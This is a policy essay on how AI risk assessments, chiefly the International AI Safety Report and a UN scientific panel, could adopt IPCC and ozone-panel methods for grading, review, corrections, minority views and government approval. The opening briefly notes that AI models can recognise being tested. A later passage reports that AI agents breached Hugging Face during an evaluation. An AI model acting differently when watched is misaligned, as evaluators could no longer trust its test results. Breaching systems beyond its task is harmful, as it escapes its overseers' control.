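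An AI model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a kind of problem that climate and ozone scientists have not faced. They have dealt with faulty instruments and dishonest reports, but what they measure has never reacted to being measured. Publishing evidence also poses a different kind of problem, at least for biology, because the traceable account that lets a reader check an IPCC finding could, in an AI risk assessment, help someone cause the harm. More staff and better laws would help with both problems, but assessors would still need methods that the IPCC and the ozone panels never had to develop.

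## Which practices AI assessments can adopt

AI assessors can borrow existing methods for most of their work. They have to choose questions, grade findings, answer reviewers and correct mistakes, as climate and ozone panels have done for decades. Since 2023, several groups have also proposed ways to organise this work for AI.

### Designs for an international assessment

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, through which governments would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its eleven authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They expected the main obstacles to be that there was little research on advanced AI to assess and that governments would politicise the work. The UN panel now does most of what this commission was meant to do, although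 its members are individual experts rather than governments.

A year later, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that no single body could do everything. Governments accept findings more readily if they help to write them, but involving all of them is slow. A narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries that care more about the benefits, while a broad one would give governments more to disagree about. The paper therefore recommended two tracks. The UN would run a broad process over several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. A separate organisation would publish an annual report, controlled by independent academics, on the risks of advanced AI.

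Only the second track exists, as the International AI Safety Report. It still lacks the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted, though they found no ideal candidate. The OECD had the experience but too few poorer countries as members, and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, had the reach but uncertain funding.

On the other track, the UN created a panel led by scientists, which the Carnegie paper had advised against. The paper warned that such a panel might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. So far the risk material has not been diluted, judging by critics' complaints that the *Preliminary Report* gave catastrophic risk too much space. The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.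 There are now two technical assessments, but governments have no process for agreeing on findings.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed combining both tracks in one body during the UN negotiations. A council of 40 governments would sit above a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups. The General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts without the council.

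Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wanted researchers to organise themselves through NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani credits the Safety Report with bringing evidence together well, but finds that nobody was helping researchers to form a consensus. NeurIPS could try a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The UN panel, created after Bommasani wrote, has taken on part of this job. The surveys would still be useful, because the panel's 40 members cannot show what thousands of researchers think. However, the conference depends heavily on industry money, and its rules against reviewing a friend's paper would do little about that dependence.

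Two later papers focus more on methods than on institutions. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) compared older UN bodies and concluded that AI needs faster reports and more knowledge from companies, without the companies' conflicts of interest. Participants at the risk-modelling workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the idea of a body that would compare independently built risk models, as the IPCC does with climate models. The paper lists the design of such a body as a topic for further research.

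The people behind these designs overlap a good deal. Robert Trager co-wrote three of them, and Bommasani and Velasco both helped write the 2026 Safety Report. The designs' shared conclusion that AI needs something like the IPCC, but faster, is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

### Grading findings

Bengio and colleagues already use graded words for likelihood in places. In a table of cyber threats, they judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and "likely" to have contributed to online influence operations, but they give no percentages. Defining these words would take almost no effort, and printing the percentages beside them would help readers, as the experiments on IPCC language showed.

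Traceable accounts take more work. Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar for risk models: a log of every assumption with its evidence and a confidence level. With this log, the people who maintain the risk model can see which assumptions to check first when a more capable AI model comes out.

The IPCC can grade many findings with confidence because it often has several independent lines of evidence and can publish all of them. AI assessors often have only one, and they may be unable to publish all of it because part belongs to a company. A formal rating could make such thin evidence look more solid than it is, so AI assessors would often have to use the IPCC's option of assigning no confidence level.

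AI assessments could also be checked sooner than the IPCC's. Many climate projections are for 2100, but a "very likely" statement about AI in 2028 can be checked in 2028. After a few editions, anyone could count how many of these statements had come true and see whether the authors were overconfident.

### Answering reviewers and correcting mistakes

The first drafts of the 2022 ozone assessment drew about 3,500 comments. If the Safety Report drew as many, each of its 30 or so writers would have to answer nearly 120, which would take about 20 hours at ten minutes a comment. That is manageable once a year. AI researchers are also used to the practice, since NeurIPS runs its peer review on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read reviews and authors' replies. The UN panel would first have to arrange an outside review.

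Publishing reviewers' comments gives authors a reason to answer them properly, but it may make company reviewers more cautious. An engineer who knows a comment will be public may have to clear it with lawyers, or may say nothing, and assessors need what that engineer knows. Assessors could withhold trade secrets and dangerous details but still publish who commented, on which passage, and whether the authors changed it.

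An error protocol would take even less work to adopt, and the Safety Report contains a statement that would be a good first case for it. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". They explain in the chapter on cyberattacks that the organisers had put those vulnerabilities there. The result is still impressive, but it does not show that AI can find 77% of the flaws that programmers leave by accident.

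The IPCC's protocol works because somebody is always responsible for old reports. Both AI bodies could assign this responsibility too, with shorter deadlines than the IPCC's. The harder problem is that people will report findings as errors when the findings are only out of date, and companies may contest findings they dislike. The IPCC counts a mistake as an error only if the authors could have avoided it at the time, and this rule would exclude most of these complaints. Publishing every correction request with its sender's name would discourage some of the rest.

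### Recording minority views

AI risk assessment already has one recorded dissent. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the 2024 interim report objected that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. Readers cannot check a complaint about tone. A useful minority view would identify the disputed finding, give reasons for disagreeing, and state what evidence would settle the matter.

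The main drawback is a longer report. Morse and colleagues think that including "all credible positions" would still save time, because authors would not have to argue until one side gave in. But somebody has to decide which positions are credible, and AI researchers disagree about so much that a report could become a list of opinions. Companies and governments would also quote whichever minority view suited them.

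The UN panel could limit this by requiring three signatures on any dissent. Its rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so no country's nationals and no company's staff could file one alone. With only 40 members, the panel could also report how many supported each main finding.

### Questions from governments

The questions put to the ozone panels mattered because the treaty's members had to make decisions soon after receiving the answers. The UN's AI panel reports to a Global Dialogue that cannot regulate anything, so nobody there needs a particular answer to make a decision.

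The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but does not define those methods. Bommasani suggests asking scientists which tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and what they cost to run. Another open question is which developers a law should cover. A US order under President Biden based this on the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some experts defend such thresholds, some think they are a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with different measures. Scientists can compare how well each measure predicts risk, and governments can then decide how many companies to regulate.

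Asking such questions takes governments little effort. But they could misuse this power by leaving out awkward subjects, as they have tried to do with IPCC outlines. The experts therefore need the right to add their own questions. The ozone panels have this right, and the UN panel already uses it.

### Experts from industry

Morse and colleagues propose barring anyone currently employed by a company or government from the main expert committee, while allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. Technology company staff make up a smaller share of the UN panel, four of its 40 members, but they also share responsibility for its general findings on risk.

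A separate technical panel would let assessors use company knowledge without giving companies a say in the assessment's findings. Its members could explain how a safeguard works, how often it fails and what it costs. They should not decide which costs are acceptable, a judgement that caused much of the trouble over methyl bromide.

Rivalry between companies helped the ozone treaty's technology panel. AI has less of it, though a company that sells safety tools may want different answers than one that sells models. Morse and colleagues also propose an industry council that could add footnotes to the report only if its members were unanimous. Large developers and small firms would rarely all agree, so the report would probably have few footnotes.

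Disclosure is still the minimum, but if all the companies wanted the same thing, disclosure would reveal the bias without correcting it. Assessors can also get some company evidence without appointing company staff to the assessment. In aviation, NASA collects safety reports because companies hesitated to give them directly to regulators. Pouget and colleagues propose similar intermediaries for AI, which would combine and anonymise company data before passing it on.

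### Updates between reports

Both AI assessments already publish short updates, but they still need to settle who should trigger them and who should check them. Morse and colleagues suggest one update from each working group every six months, plus extra reports on urgent topics. Governments and the expert committee could request the extra reports, but the working group's chair would decide whether to produce them. Otherwise, requests from 193 governments could easily fill the time of 40 part-time experts.

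The ozone panels' early findings on CFC-11 drew on an established monitoring network, whereas AI assessors often have to rely on what a company has just disclosed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, yet journalists may give them just as much attention. Giving two or three outside reviewers a week to comment would not delay a brief much. The panel could then reconsider the brief's findings for the next annual report, when it had more time.

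### One finding, redrafted

In their summary of cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues conclude: "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain." The table below illustrates how that finding might look with several of these practices applied. The evidence comes from their chapter, but the ratings, the minority view and the review date are invented.

| Part | Illustrative text |
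|---|---|
| First finding | AI systems help attackers to find software flaws and write malicious code (robust evidence, high agreement, high confidence). |
| Evidence | In a competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. AI companies report that criminals and groups linked to governments use their models. |
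| Second finding | It is not known whether AI helps attackers or defenders more (limited evidence, low agreement, no confidence level). |
| Evidence | Both sides can use AI to find flaws. Recorded attacks have increased, but better detection may explain part of the increase. |
| Minority view | Three of 30 authors think attackers have the advantage for now, because defenders of critical services must wait for quality standards for AI tools and attackers need not. They would reconsider if such standards came into use. |
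| Literature cut-off | 30 November 2025 |
| Review | By 1 August 2026, or as soon as investigators confirm that an AI system has carried out a real attack from start to finish. |

The redraft separates something the authors know from something they don't. A minister who remembered only the original sentence might think the whole subject was uncertain.

The method is difficult to apply because "benefit" has no agreed measure and the answer may differ between a large bank and a small clinic. Authors could replace "benefit" with something they can count, such as how often attackers exploit a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, but that would be a narrower question than the one governments are asking.

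The "robust" rating is also debatable. Many reports of misuse come from AI companies describing their own products, and others from firms that sell protection against attacks. A strict team might count them all as one line of evidence and choose "medium". No one has polled the authors, so a survey like those proposed for NeurIPS would give the "high agreement" rating a firmer basis.

The review date would have been useful almost at once. When Bengio and colleagues finished writing, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. By September, the UN panel was describing how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face during an evaluation. Even with a carefully worded trigger, Bengio and colleagues would have had to decide whether this counted as such an attack, because the systems were real but no human attacker had chosen the target.

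The redraft is also more than ten times as long as the original sentence. Authors could redraft the ten or twenty most important findings this way, but would have to treat the others more briefly.

### Line-by-line approval

Governments would want to negotiate many points in that table. For example, the first finding rests partly on reports about groups linked to governments, and some delegates would probably want the mention of those links removed.

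The best reason to let governments negotiate the findings is that the United States and China might come to accept them as their own. No international agreement on advanced AI would achieve much without those two countries. The United Nations panel wrote in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". If both governments had approved that sentence, their diplomats could start from it instead of arguing about whether it was true. Pouget and colleagues also value the negotiation itself, because officials get to know the science and each other, and meet again in other talks.

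But approval creates ownership only among governments that take part. The United States has opposed the UN panel and stopped attending IPCC meetings. China voted for the panel's members, but it might still reject a sentence about its own companies or hackers. A government can also approve a text and then disown it, as the United States did in 2018.

Delay is the more predictable drawback. The IPCC's final round of government comments, revisions and negotiation takes at least 11 weeks, a quarter of the time between the first two reports of the UN's AI panel. If the trend cited by the AI panel continued, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow by roughly 30 to 55% in those 11 weeks.

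Authors would also find it harder to resist governments' changes than they do in climate science. When a chapter reports limited evidence and low agreement, governments could change a summary sentence substantially with little in the chapter to contradict them, leaving authors without grounds to object. Pouget and colleagues, who favour an IPCC-style process at the UN, accept that politics is most likely to dilute findings where uncertainty is greatest. Small delegations would struggle even more than at the IPCC, because most countries have no one who can assess the most capable models. If governments dispute enough subjects, they can end up with no summary, as UNEP found in Nairobi.

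Several weaker forms of consent would avoid some of these problems.

| Form of consent | Where it comes from | What governments can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the questions | The ozone treaty, and the Carnegie paper's annual technical report | The subjects, but not the answers |
| Comment on drafts, then acknowledge the finished report | The UN's scientific committee on radiation | Nothing directly, since the authors can reject comments |
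| Approve a summary in less detail than the IPCC does | The intergovernmental platform on biodiversity (IPBES) | The summary |
| Amend the report by a two-thirds vote | Morse and colleagues | Any sentence, if enough governments agree |
| Approve a short list of findings | A reduced version of the IPCC's summary | Only the wording of the list |

Approving the questions is quick, but a government that asked a question can still reject the answer. The radiation committee, set up in 1955, gives governments a somewhat larger role. They supply data and review its drafts, and the General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging its reports. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. The General Assembly could still acknowledge the UN panel's reports with very little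 effort. Doing so would show how many governments accepted a report as a basis for discussion, though not that they agreed with each finding.

Governments also have strong economic interests in the field IPBES covers, and they approve its summaries with less line-by-line scrutiny. Velasco and colleagues note that government involvement may still shape IPBES's priorities. Its assessments take about three years, so its procedure would have to be much faster to suit AI.

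The two-thirds rule would prevent one government from holding up a sentence. In a council of 40, changing the experts' wording would take 27 votes, so any 14 governments could protect it. Outvoted governments could add a footnote. But Morse and colleagues would also require two-thirds to approve the whole report, so 14 governments could block its release as an approved text. The rule also works against the main reason for approval. If the United States or China were outvoted, the report would come out on time, but with a footnote explaining why that government did not accept the finding.

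A short list of negotiated findings seems the most promising form to try. The experts would first publish their full report and their own summary on a fixed date, so that no government could hold them back. Delegates would then meet for two or three days to consider perhaps ten findings unlikely to go out of date within a year. Any finding they could not agree on would stay on the list in the experts' words, with the names of the governments that objected. This would prevent governments from deleting true sentences, as they can at the IPCC, and objecting to a finding would only draw attention to it.

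Some governments might refuse to take part on those terms, and the approved list could overshadow the experts' fuller summary. Ten agreed findings might also be bland. But the meeting would cost far less than an IPCC session, and if the United States or China stayed away, the experts' report would already be published.
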